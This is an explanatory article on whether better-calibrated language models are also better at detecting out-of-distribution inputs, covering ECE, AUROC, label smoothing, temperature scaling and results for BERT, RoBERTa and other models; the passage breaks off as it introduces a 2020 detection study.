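# Does better calibration predict better out-of-distribution detection in language models?

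## What calibration and out-of-distribution detection each measure

A language model that classifies texts or answers questions can attach a probability to each output. The people who deploy it want this probability to be accurate. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. They also want to use the probability to detect inputs unlike the training data, because a classifier trained on film reviews will label a legal contract too, and the label won't show that the input is unfamiliar. This is called *out-of-distribution detection*, or OOD detection. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise.

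Whether a better calibrated model will also be better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs depends a good deal on what "calibrated" means and which data it refers to. It seems natural to expect the two to go together, because the goals sound alike and much of the literature groups both under "uncertainty".

### From raw scores to confidence

A classifier with $K$ possible labels computes one raw score, or *logit*, for each label. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

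$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a review a score of 3 for "positive" and 1 for "negative". The exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7, so the probabilities come out at 0.88 and 0.12. The model predicts "positive", and its *confidence* is the largest softmax probability, 0.88. For a language model that generates text, confidence is likewise the probability that the model gives its own answer. (Such a model can also write out a probability of being right, in words or numbers. This is its *stated confidence*.)

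The softmax formula does not account for how familiar the input is. Its probabilities add up to one over the known labels for any text, and its exponential turns modest differences between scores into large differences between probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

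### Calibration and its error

The standard definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The probability here is taken over inputs and labels from a particular distribution, so calibration is always relative to that distribution. A model that is well calibrated on one source of data may be badly calibrated on another.

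With a finite test set there are rarely two answers at exactly the same confidence, so in practice one sorts the answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compares averages. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf the accuracy and mean confidence inside the bin. Take 100 answers, of which 60 fall in a bin with mean confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and 40 in a bin with mean confidence 0.65 and accuracy 0.55. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.07$.

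The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes two known defects of ECE. Its value changes with the number of bins, and it can be brought to zero by giving every input the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy. *Beyond ECE* (2026) uses the same example to show that ECE can be zero even when confidence carries no information about individual cases.

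ECE captures only calibration, so a model can score perfectly on it even if its confidence gives users no indication of which answers to doubt. Other measures, such as the Brier score, avoid this problem. The Brier score is the squared distance between predicted probabilities and outcomes. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) decomposes it into uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Reliability measures calibration. Resolution measures how far individual predictions move away from the average one, and it is zero when a model has the same confidence in every answer.

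### Detection as a ranking problem

An OOD detector gives each input a score $S$, higher for more suspicious inputs, and flags those above a threshold. The simplest detector, used by Hendrycks and Gimpel, needs only the model's confidence. It treats low confidence as the sign of an unfamiliar input, so $S = -\hat{P}$. Instead of using confidence, *feature-distance detectors* measure how far the model's internal representation of the input is from those of the training data.

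The usual yardstick is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S_{\text{out}} > S_{\text{in}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S_{\text{out}} = S_{\text{in}})$$

Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A second measure fixes one operating point. FAR95, which *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) reports for text classifiers, sets the threshold $\tau$ so that it catches 95% of the OOD inputs and then counts the false alarms:

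$$\text{FAR95} = \Pr(S_{\text{in}} \geq \tau), \quad \text{where } \Pr(S_{\text{out}} \geq \tau) = 0.95$$

Lower is better. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. Halve every score and neither changes.

*Failure detection* uses the same arithmetic for a different pair of groups. The aim is to rank the model's wrong answers below its right ones by confidence, wherever the inputs come from. In the notation of *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), with $C^+$ and $C^-$ for the confidence of a random right and a random wrong answer,

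$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{failure}} = \Pr(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(C^+ = C^-)$$

How well a model detects its own errors can differ a lot from how well it detects out-of-distribution inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured both on small text models that predate today's language models. Their topic classifier, trained on 15 of the 20 subjects in a newsgroup collection, reached an AUROC of 89% at detecting its own errors and 75% at detecting posts from the five missing subjects. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text reached 96% for errors but only 61% for words from weblogs. A sentiment classifier scored higher on out-of-distribution inputs, with 94 to 95% for reviews from other collections and 82% for errors.

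Evidence from image classifiers suggests that confidence mainly signals error. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 56 image classifiers, found that confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 85%. Confidence separated in-distribution from OOD images much less well when the classifier had misclassified the in-distribution images.

### Four models with the same accuracy

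We might expect better calibration to help with out-of-distribution detection because models tend to do worse on unfamiliar inputs. If confidence matches accuracy, it should fall on those inputs, and a threshold on confidence should then catch them. Ovadia and colleagues describe a similar ideal, in which a model calibrated on the original data stays calibrated as the data shift, with its uncertainty rising as its accuracy drops.

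Consider four models that give identical answers and differ only in their confidence. Each gets 90 of 100 in-distribution inputs right and 60 of 100 OOD inputs right. (The OOD inputs still have valid labels. Think of a sentiment classifier that moves from film reviews to product reviews.)

| Model | Confidence, in-distribution | Confidence, OOD | ECE, in-distribution | ECE, OOD | ECE, all 200 inputs | AUROC for OOD detection |
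|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 50% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 50% |
| D | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 100% |

Model A has an ECE of zero on the kind of test set that most papers report, but it cannot distinguish OOD inputs from in-distribution ones because it gives every input the same score. Any threshold that flags the OOD inputs also flags every in-distribution input, so FAR95 is 100%.

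Model C is calibrated on the pool of all 200 inputs, whose overall accuracy is 0.75, but it can't detect OOD inputs either. Its calibration holds only for an even mix of the two sources. If three quarters of the inputs were OOD, accuracy would fall to 0.675 and its constant confidence of 0.75 would be too high.

Model D is overconfident everywhere and has the largest error on the pool, but a threshold of 0.97 separates the two groups perfectly. So good calibration does not imply good detection (A and C), or the reverse (D).

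Recalibrating D by replacing 0.99 with 0.90 and 0.95 with 0.60 turns it into B. The inputs stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. *Beyond ECE* gives the general result that recalibration leaves the AUROC unchanged if it preserves the ranking. Temperature scaling, the most common method, may not always preserve it. Choosing the value 0.60 also requires labelled OOD data, which the people who calibrate a model usually don't have. No order-preserving correction can improve A's AUROC, because A doesn't rank the inputs at all.

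Even B, which has ideal results on every measure in the table, is mediocre at detecting its own mistakes. It gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones at confidence 0.90, and 60 right and 40 wrong at 0.60. Its failure-detection AUROC is 70% when the two sources are pooled, but 50% within each source.

### What calibration does fix

B is the only model in the table that is calibrated within each source separately, and that stronger condition has a real consequence. If confidence equals the chance of being right at every level, then averaging over all inputs from one source gives

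$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{P}] = \Pr(\hat{Y} = Y) = \text{accuracy.}$$

Apply this to both sources and subtract:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\hat{P}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\hat{P}] = \text{accuracy}_{\text{in}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{out}}$$

The gap in mean confidence equals the gap in accuracy, which is 0.30 for B. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to image classifiers. Mean confidence on a new dataset overstated accuracy there because the classifiers were not calibrated on it. But the difference in mean confidence between the old and new data still predicted the loss of accuracy well, and it cut the prediction error by nearly half compared with other methods. This difference is useful for monitoring a whole stream of inputs, but it doesn't identify which inputs to flag.

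Changing only B's confidence on the OOD inputs shows why. In a task with more than five labels, B could give half of the OOD inputs confidence 1.0 and answer all of them correctly, and give the other half 0.2 and answer one in five correctly. Accuracy on the OOD inputs is still 60%, mean confidence is still 0.60, and the ECE is still zero on both sources. But half of the OOD inputs now have higher confidence than the in-distribution inputs, which all have 0.90, and half have lower, so the AUROC drops from 100% to 50%. The AUROC depends on how much the two distributions of confidence scores overlap, which their means do not determine.

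A large enough loss of accuracy does force some separation. With $K$ labels, confidence lies between $1/K$ and 1, so no two confidences differ by more than $1 - 1/K$. If $\Delta$ is the accuracy gap, and the model is calibrated within both sources, it follows that

$$\text{AUROC} \geq \frac{\Delta}{1 - 1/K}$$

With a gap of 0.30, the guarantee is 60% for two labels but only about 30% for many labels, which is worse than guessing and therefore useless as a guarantee. The guarantee beats chance only if accuracy falls by more than 25 points in a two-label task, or by nearly 50 points in a task with many labels.

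Some researchers train for calibration on several domains at once to help models generalize to new ones. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) proves, for linear models, that calibration across multiple domains rules out reliance on spurious correlations, and reports that tuning classifiers towards it improved their performance on unseen domains. This improvement could make out-of-distribution detection harder, because if a model is as accurate on the new domain as on the old one, calibrated confidence will on average be just as high there.

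### Inputs with no right answer

Everything so far assumes *domain change* (also called covariate or background shift), where the topic, genre or style of the text shifts but the labels still apply. The other main case is *new classes*, or semantic shift, where the correct label was never among the training labels. For example, a bank's chatbot trained to recognise requests about cards and transfers may receive a question about the weather.

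A softmax classifier cannot be calibrated on inputs whose true class is not among its labels. Every label it can give is wrong, so its accuracy on these inputs is zero, and calibrated confidence would also have to be zero. But softmax scores over $K$ labels add up to one, so the largest is at least $1/K$, which is 0.5 for two labels, 0.1 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred. On a set made up entirely of such inputs, the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the mean confidence, so no adjustment of the softmax scores can bring it below $1/K$.

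With a hundred labels, the floor is low enough to ignore in practice. A larger difficulty is that calibration on the known classes doesn't constrain confidence on other inputs. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) argues that because OOD inputs come from a different distribution by definition, calibration on in-distribution data may have no influence on how confidence changes for them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier given a picture of an aeroplane. If the picture happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may be very confident. Its uncertainty is about which known label fits, while OOD detection requires determining whether any of them does.

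One remedy is to redefine calibration. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, add a "none of these" label and ask for calibration over the enlarged set of labels, so that an unfamiliar input has a right answer. Because they have no OOD data to train on, they give the extra label to the 5% of in-distribution validation inputs that look most atypical, and fit the correction to those. Calibration in this sense includes OOD detection, but only because the detector is now part of what one calibrates.

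### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Papers use "calibration" for at least three properties, and a claim that calibration helps out-of-distribution detection may be trivial or surprising depending on which property is meant.

| Data | Requirement | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Confidence matches accuracy | ECE on the ordinary test set |
| Shifted, with valid labels | Confidence still matches accuracy | ECE on labelled data from the new domain |
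| Inputs with no valid label | Output close to uniform, about $1/K$ per label | Confidence or entropy, or a detection score |

A model whose confidence matches its accuracy on the ordinary test set is not necessarily well calibrated on shifted data. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019, mostly with image classifiers, that adjusting confidence on held-out in-distribution data produced good calibration on the test set but did not guarantee it under shift.

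The near-uniform requirement differs from the others because it ties confidence to whether an input is unfamiliar, not to accuracy. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) adopts it explicitly, saying that a well-calibrated model should give each of the $K$ labels probability $1/K$ on an OOD input. *CSI* (2020), a paper on detecting novel images, similarly lists OOD detection, measured by AUROC, as one of two types of calibration. If "calibrated" means near-uniform output on unfamiliar inputs, a calibrated model that is confident on familiar inputs detects the unfamiliar ones almost by definition. Whether better calibration predicts better OOD detection is therefore worth testing only when calibration means that confidence matches accuracy.

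Kong and colleagues distinguish their notion from the AUROC because a model can rank OOD inputs below the rest and still give them high confidence, as D does. They count that as a failure, so they score detectors only at low confidence thresholds, below 0.5 in their main results, where D would flag nothing.

### Ranking and calibration as separate requirements

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) give the most direct statement that the two properties are independent. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, a paper on images, they argue that a confidence score can be perfectly calibrated without ranking cases at all, and can rank them perfectly without being calibrated. They say calibration is needed when the number itself is used, as when a doctor acts on "80% likely" or a rule sets a fixed cut-off on the risk. Setting aside doubtful cases requires only a ranking,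 because the threshold can be chosen on validation data, for instance to filter out 20% of cases or leave at most 5% errors, whether or not a score of 0.8 means 80%. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that such a threshold can itself fail under distribution shift.

If a model makes any mistakes, its softmax confidence cannot be perfectly calibrated and also rank every right answer above every wrong one. Meeting both conditions would require a confidence of 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one, but softmax confidence over $K$ classes is never below $1/K$.

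Recent work on language models that reason at length before answering makes the same distinction. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates confidence by AUROC rather than ECE because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale even when its ranking of answers is informative.

Jaeger and colleagues are mainly concerned with failure detection, and they object to using OOD detection as a substitute for it. The label "outlier" doesn't depend on whether the classifier was right, and under domain shift it is partly subjective. OOD evaluation penalizes a detector for flagging an in-distribution input that the model got wrong, even though a user would probably want that input flagged.

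Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, show that the conflict is built into the mathematics. If rejecting an input costs $c$ and a wrong answer costs 1, the best rule for failure detection is to keep an input when

$$\max_y \Pr(y \mid x) \geq 1 - c.$$

The best rule for OOD detection is to keep it when

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{out})} > \frac{1 - \pi}{\pi},$$

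where $\pi$ is the share of in-distribution inputs. The labels $y$ do not appear in the OOD rule at all. Zhu and colleagues picture two classes as overlapping bell curves on a line. Errors pile up between the curves, where confidence is low. OOD inputs may lie there too, and then low confidence catches both. They may also lie far out on either side, where the classifier has no doubt which curve is nearer and confidence is close to 1. A classifier whose confidence equalled the true probability of each known label for every single input, a much stronger property than calibration, would still miss them.

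These arguments show that calibration and out-of-distribution detection can be independent, which is hard to dispute, but they give little evidence of how often the two are unrelated in practice. Logically independent properties can still go together in the models people train if the same change, such as more pre-training data, improves both.

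## BERT and RoBERTa against ESIM: calibration on unfamiliar domains

Pre-training could plausibly improve both calibration and detection. Desai and Durrett (2020) measured calibration in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*. They compared BERT and RoBERTa, which learn from general text before they learn a task, with two older models that don't.

The older models are Decomposable Attention (DA), with 382,000 parameters, and ESIM (the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model), with 4 million. Both start from GloVe vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. The rest of the network starts from random values and learns only from the task's labelled examples. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers with 110 million parameters each. During *pre-training* they learn to fill in words hidden from ordinary text, so the whole network has learned something about language before *fine-tuning*,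 which continues the training on labelled examples. RoBERTa shares BERT's design but was pre-trained on a larger corpus and for more steps.

### Three tasks, each with an unfamiliar test set

Desai and Durrett trained each model for a task on one dataset, then tested it on held-out examples from that dataset and on a second dataset from a different domain. Both datasets use the same labels, so the test introduces no new classes.

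- **SNLI to MNLI.** The model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. MNLI asks the same about text from several genres.
- **QQP to TwitterPPDB.** The model decides whether two texts mean the same thing. QQP contains pairs of questions from the website Quora. TwitterPPDB contains pairs of tweets, which count as paraphrases if they share a link.
- **SWAG to HellaSWAG.** The model picks the most plausible of four continuations. HellaSWAG's creators designed it to defeat pre-trained models, with examples that exploit those models' statistical biases.

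The results are averages over five training runs, with ECE computed from ten bins and given here in percentage points.

| Task | Model | ECE, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI to MNLI | DA | 1.02 | 8.79 | 84.63 | 57.12 |
| | ESIM | 1.33 | 12.78 | 88.32 | 60.91 |
| | BERT | 2.54 | 7.03 | 90.04 | 73.52 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.93 | 3.62 | 91.23 | 78.79 |
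| QQP to TwitterPPDB | DA | 3.37 | 9.79 | 85.85 | 83.36 |
| | ESIM | 3.65 | 8.38 | 87.75 | 84.00 |
| | BERT | 2.71 | 8.51 | 90.27 | 87.63 |
| | RoBERTa | 2.33 | 9.55 | 91.11 | 86.72 |
| SWAG to HellaSWAG | DA | 5.98 | 40.37 | 46.80 | 32.48 |
| | ESIM | 7.01 | 19.57 | 52.09 | 32.08 |
| | BERT | 2.49 | 12.62 | 79.40 | 34.48 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.76 | 11.93 | 82.45 | 41.68 |

On MNLI, RoBERTa's calibration error is 3.62 and ESIM's is 12.78, which is the basis for the paper's headline claim that pre-training can make calibration error 3.5 times lower. BERT and RoBERTa are also better calibrated than ESIM on HellaSWAG. On TwitterPPDB, however, ESIM has the lowest error, with BERT's slightly higher and RoBERTa's more than a point above ESIM's.

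Calibration on familiar data was a poor predictor of calibration on unfamiliar data. The two models without pre-training had the lowest calibration errors of the four on SNLI but the highest on MNLI. The rank correlation between the models' ECEs on the two datasets in each pair is −0.6 for SNLI and MNLI, −0.4 for QQP and TwitterPPDB, and 0.8 for SWAG and HellaSWAG. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but someone who chose the model with the lowest ECE on SNLI would have picked DA, whose ECE on MNLI is more than twice RoBERTa's.

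RoBERTa was better calibrated than ESIM on MNLI partly because it made fewer mistakes there. Its accuracy fell by 12 points, while ESIM's fell by 27, so RoBERTa's confidence needed to drop less to match its accuracy.

### How far confidence fell

Desai and Durrett did not measure detection. They regard calibration as the more general tool, because detection assumes that domains have sharp boundaries. But their results do contain some information about whether confidence could serve as a detector, because ECE limits how far mean confidence can lie from accuracy:

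$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{P}] - \text{accuracy}\,\bigr| \leq \text{ECE}$$

ESIM's mean confidence was therefore at least 87.0% on SNLI and at most 73.7% on MNLI, a drop of at least 13 points. The corrections RoBERTa needed suggest that it was overconfident on both datasets, so its mean confidence was probably close to the upper limits of 93.2% on SNLI and 82.4% on MNLI, a drop of about 11 points. ESIM's confidence probably fell further, even though ESIM was much worse calibrated than RoBERTa on MNLI.

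RoBERTa was better calibrated than DA on HellaSWAG, and its mean confidence also dropped more from SWAG to HellaSWAG, by at least 27 points. DA's mean confidence was at most 52.8% on SWAG. If its calibration error on HellaSWAG was all overconfidence, its mean confidence rose to about 73% there, even though its accuracy was little better than guessing.

TwitterPPDB looks worst for detection. If the errors there were also overconfidence, BERT and RoBERTa had a mean confidence of about 96% on tweets, against at most 93.4% on the Quora questions they had trained on. A detector that treats low confidence as a warning sign might then flag more of the familiar questions than of the tweets. (These are estimates of means, and means don't determine the AUROC.)

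### Label smoothing and the direction of the error

Desai and Durrett also trained BERT and RoBERTa with *label smoothing*, which teaches a model to be less confident. Ordinary training sets a target probability of 100% for the correct label, but they set it to 90% and divided the other 10% equally among the wrong labels.

| Dataset | BERT, ordinary | BERT, smoothed | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, smoothed |
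|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.54 | 7.12 | 1.93 | 6.38 |
| QQP | 2.71 | 6.33 | 2.33 | 6.11 |
| SWAG | 2.49 | 10.01 | 1.76 | 8.81 |
| MNLI | 7.03 | 3.74 | 3.62 | 4.50 |
| TwitterPPDB | 8.51 | 6.30 | 9.55 | 8.91 |
| HellaSWAG | 12.62 | 5.73 | 11.93 | 2.14 |

Smoothing made calibration worse on every familiar dataset and better on the unfamiliar ones, except for RoBERTa on MNLI. It raised RoBERTa's calibration error on SWAG from 1.76 to 8.81 and cut it on HellaSWAG from 11.93 to 2.14.

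Smoothing can raise ECE on one dataset and lower it on another because ECE ignores the sign of the error. On SWAG, RoBERTa's confidence was already about right, so lowering it made the model underconfident. On HellaSWAG, its accuracy fell to 42% but its mean confidence was still around 54%, so lowering confidence by about the same amount brought it close to the accuracy. This improvement didn't require the smoothed model to distinguish HellaSWAG from familiar data. Assuming that smoothing left accuracy roughly unchanged, mean confidence fell by 10 to 14 points on HellaSWAG and by about 11 on SWAG. The gap in mean confidence between the two datasets, which a detector could use, stayed at 30 points or a little more.

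*A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) reports the mean confidences needed to check this explanation for T5, a pre-trained model. On Amazon product reviews, where T5's accuracy was 91%, smoothing lowered its confidence from 96% to 86%. Its confidence went from too high to too low, and ECE rose from 4.86 to 6.78. On MNLI, the familiar dataset in this experiment, T5 began further above its accuracy of 86.5%. Smoothing lowered its confidence from 95% to 86%, and ECE fell from 8.35 to 3.41. The effect of smoothing on calibration therefore depends on how overconfident the model was to begin with, and overconfidence is most common on unfamiliar data.

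Chen and colleagues also tested T5 on six unfamiliar datasets. Smoothing reduced ECE on all six, by 7 to 11 points on five of them, while the gap in mean confidence between familiar and unfamiliar data became slightly smaller in every case. (Direct tests of what smoothing does to detection come later.)

Image classifiers show the same dependence on the direction of miscalibration. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image models tend to be underconfident on familiar pictures, so a shift that lowers their accuracy brings it closer to their confidence and reduces their ECE. The older models in its comparison become overconfident under the same shifts.

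Label smoothing does not reliably fix calibration in today's language models, though. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trained several models on one set of open-ended questions and tested them on another. With label smoothing, a version of ECE adapted to free-form answers was as high as 1.0, the maximum, and the paper includes the method only as a cautionary baseline.

### Temperatures fitted on familiar data

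*Temperature scaling* adjusts a trained model's confidence by dividing its raw scores by one fitted number, $T$, before the softmax. This lowers confidence if $T$ is above 1 and raises it if $T$ is below 1. Desai and Durrett fitted $T$ separately for each dataset.

| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| QQP | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| SWAG | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| MNLI | 1.41 | 1.25 |
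| TwitterPPDB | 2.91 | 2.79 |
| HellaSWAG | 3.61 | 2.77 |

These temperatures change confidence by very different amounts. The sentiment classifier described earlier had raw scores of 3 and 1, which gave a confidence of 0.88. A temperature of 1.10 lowers that to 0.86, and a temperature of 2.77 lowers it to 0.67.

Someone with labels only for familiar data would get the small correction. The temperature fitted on SWAG reduced RoBERTa's calibration error on HellaSWAG only from 11.93 to 11.22. BERT's fitted temperature of 0.99 made it more confident, which raised its error slightly, from 12.62 to 12.83. The method worked on MNLI, where the familiar and unfamiliar datasets needed similar temperatures, and cut RoBERTa's error from 3.62 to 1.46.

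Desai and Durrett suggest that the temperature a dataset needs may be closely related to the strength of the shift. Loss of accuracy can't be the right measure of that strength, because RoBERTa lost 4 points on TwitterPPDB and 41 on HellaSWAG but needed almost the same temperature for both. No single temperature suits both SWAG and HellaSWAG. A system would have to detect unfamiliar inputs before it could apply the larger correction to them, so good calibration under shift would depend on detection rather than the reverse.

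### How stable the comparison is

The HellaSWAG results deserve some caution, both because the dataset is adversarial and because the results depend heavily on which half of the development set is used. Desai and Durrett split each development set in half, tested on one half and reported results for the other in an appendix. On the appendix half of HellaSWAG, RoBERTa's accuracy was 59%, compared with 42% on the test half, and its ECE was 5.71. BERT's ECE was 2.24, compared with 12.62 on the test half. Each half has about 5,000 examples, so chance can't explain the 17-point gap in accuracy, and the halves must differ in content. BERT's temperature of 3.61 would make little sense on the appendix half, where its ECE was already 2.24.

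The order of BERT and RoBERTa also changes between halves. On the appendix halves, RoBERTa has the lower error on TwitterPPDB (9.57 against 11.30), and BERT has the lower error on HellaSWAG.

A later replication broadly supports these results. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, trained RoBERTa again on the same data and got calibration errors of 4.06 on MNLI, 10.09 on TwitterPPDB and 8.80 on HellaSWAG.

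### The 2021 GLUE study

Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, reached a less favourable verdict on the same base model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and concluded that fine-tuned models are usually not calibrated out of the box. The average ECE was 5.80 on familiar data and 19.30 on unfamiliar data. A version of temperature scaling reduced the second figure only to 16.35. (Kong and colleagues had already found BERT less well calibrated than a small convolutional network.)

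The less favorable results come mainly from harder tests. The tests on unfamiliar data covered eleven pairings of a training task with a different test task of the same broad type, and accuracy averaged only 53%. In some pairings, the question changed as well as the text. For example, a model trained on QNLI to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question then had to judge whether one statement follows from another. But the two studies' results also differ slightly where they overlap. RoBERTa's calibration error on QQP itself was 2.33 in the first study and 4.2 in the second.

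A model's ECE on familiar data can be a poor guide to its ECE on other data. Two of the GLUE models each had an ECE of 4.1 on their own task. On three other datasets, the one trained on QNLI had ECEs between 26.4 and 40.0, while the one trained on WNLI, a set of pronoun puzzles, had ECEs between 1.2 and 16.2.

The WNLI model was better calibrated because it had learned almost nothing. Its accuracy was 55.6% on its own two-label task and 50.1% on QNLI, where its Brier score was 0.25, the same as a constant confidence of 50% would give. Its ECE of 1.2 on QNLI is the lowest for unfamiliar data mentioned so far, but like model A in the earlier table, it gives almost every input the same confidence, so its confidence is of little use for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

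### Whether pre-training deserves the credit

BERT and RoBERTa differ from ESIM in architecture as well as pre-training, and they have 27 times as many parameters, so we can't tell from the 2020 comparison which difference mattered.

Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of pre-training by comparing T5 with the same network started from random values, an LSTM (an older type of network, which ESIM also uses) and two classifiers based on word counts. They dispute that pre-training improves calibration. In their experiments, it made models more accurate but also more confident in their wrong answers, so whether ECE rose or fell depended on whether accuracy or confidence grew faster on the dataset in question. They attribute the low ECE of pre-trained models on familiar data to high accuracy combined with high confidence in nearly every answer, which means ECE rises when accuracy drops. On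 HANS, an unfamiliar counterpart to MNLI, T5 was right 55% of the time with a mean confidence of 92%, only 2.5 points below its confidence on MNLI.

They add that how much shift harms calibration depends on the choice of datasets. Calibration can improve when a model trains on a hard dataset and is tested on one where it is more accurate.

He and colleagues attribute the problem to fine-tuning. They first tested pre-trained RoBERTa on filling in hidden words in text from seven datasets and found calibration errors between 2.7 and 7.5, with TwitterPPDB the highest. Hiding half of the words instead of 15% raised the errors only modestly. They then fine-tuned the model to detect paraphrases on QQP and tracked its confidence on Quora questions, tweets and Wikipedia passages, the last of which don't suit the task at all. Throughout training, the model was more confident about the Wikipedia passages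 than about the questions or tweets, and after three passes through the data its confidence on them was nearly 100%. Neither temperature scaling nor stopping early fixed this.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning overwrites what pre-training had learned, so representations of text from different domains, which lie apart in the pre-trained model, become hard to distinguish. To test this, they kept training the model on its original task during fine-tuning, using text from the pre-training corpus and the pre-trained model's predictions as targets. ECE on TwitterPPDB fell from 10.09 to 1.27 with accuracy unchanged, and confidence on Wikipedia passages also fell. This single change improved calibration under shift and made confidence more useful for spotting unfamiliar input.

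However, calibration on familiar data would not have identified the best method. A variant given extra training on the task's own text had the lowest ECE on QQP, 0.57, but 6.49 on TwitterPPDB. That variant's internal representations made the Wikipedia passages easy to tell apart, but its confidence separated them less well.

Evidence from images is more favourable to pre-training. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pre-trained models were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and the researchers used a separate test to attribute the gain to pre-training rather than size. They also found that methods that improve calibration under shift often worsen it on familiar data, the same trade-off that label smoothing produced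 in BERT and RoBERTa.

The kind of pre-training may matter too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared models pre-trained on satellite images with general-purpose ones and found no meaningful difference in calibration on clean satellite images. On degraded images, the satellite models had higher ECE in all 15 conditions. The two groups also differ in architecture and training recipe, so the pre-training data may not explain the gap.

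### Large language models

Nearly all current language models are extensively pre-trained, so recent work on text mostly examines how later training affects their calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to follow requests. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and ECE by 13.1%. Putting questions in the chat format that most people use added another 2.74% to ECE. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) found that standard fine-tuning can similarly worsen the calibration of stated confidence, raising the Brier score by 14.7 points in one case.

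*The Magic Correlations* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that the match between confidence and accuracy established in pre-training carries through fine-tuning, but it measures that match by correlation, which is about 0.8 on science tasks. Both results can be true, because adding the same amount to every confidence score would raise ECE without changing the correlation. A detector that only ranks inputs by confidence would also be unaffected.

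Fewer of these studies test calibration under shift. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on easy science questions and tested it on three other question sets. It reports that the model stayed well calibrated on those sets when trained with a method designed to preserve its early uncertainty, which fits He and colleagues' account of what fine-tuning destroys.

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, studied a milder shift, in which only the frequency of each class changes. They compared DeBERTa, a fine-tuned relative of BERT, with Jev, a commercial model that its vendor describes as calibrated and that chooses among given options without task-specific training. Under moderate shifts, Jev's ECE grew significantly more than DeBERTa's on only one of five datasets, by 1.7 points. Jev's ECE differed much more between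 tasks. Before any shift, it was 9.5 points on financial sentiment and 27.9 on hate speech.

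## Pre-trained and older models as detectors of unfamiliar text

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, also from 2020, measured detection, which Desai and Durrett did not, for a similar mix of pre-trained and older models. It compared eleven classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive or negative, all trained on SST-2, a collection of short reviews by critics. The researchers recorded each classifier's confidence on SST-2 test reviews and on text from five other sources, and treated low confidence as the sign of unfamiliar text.

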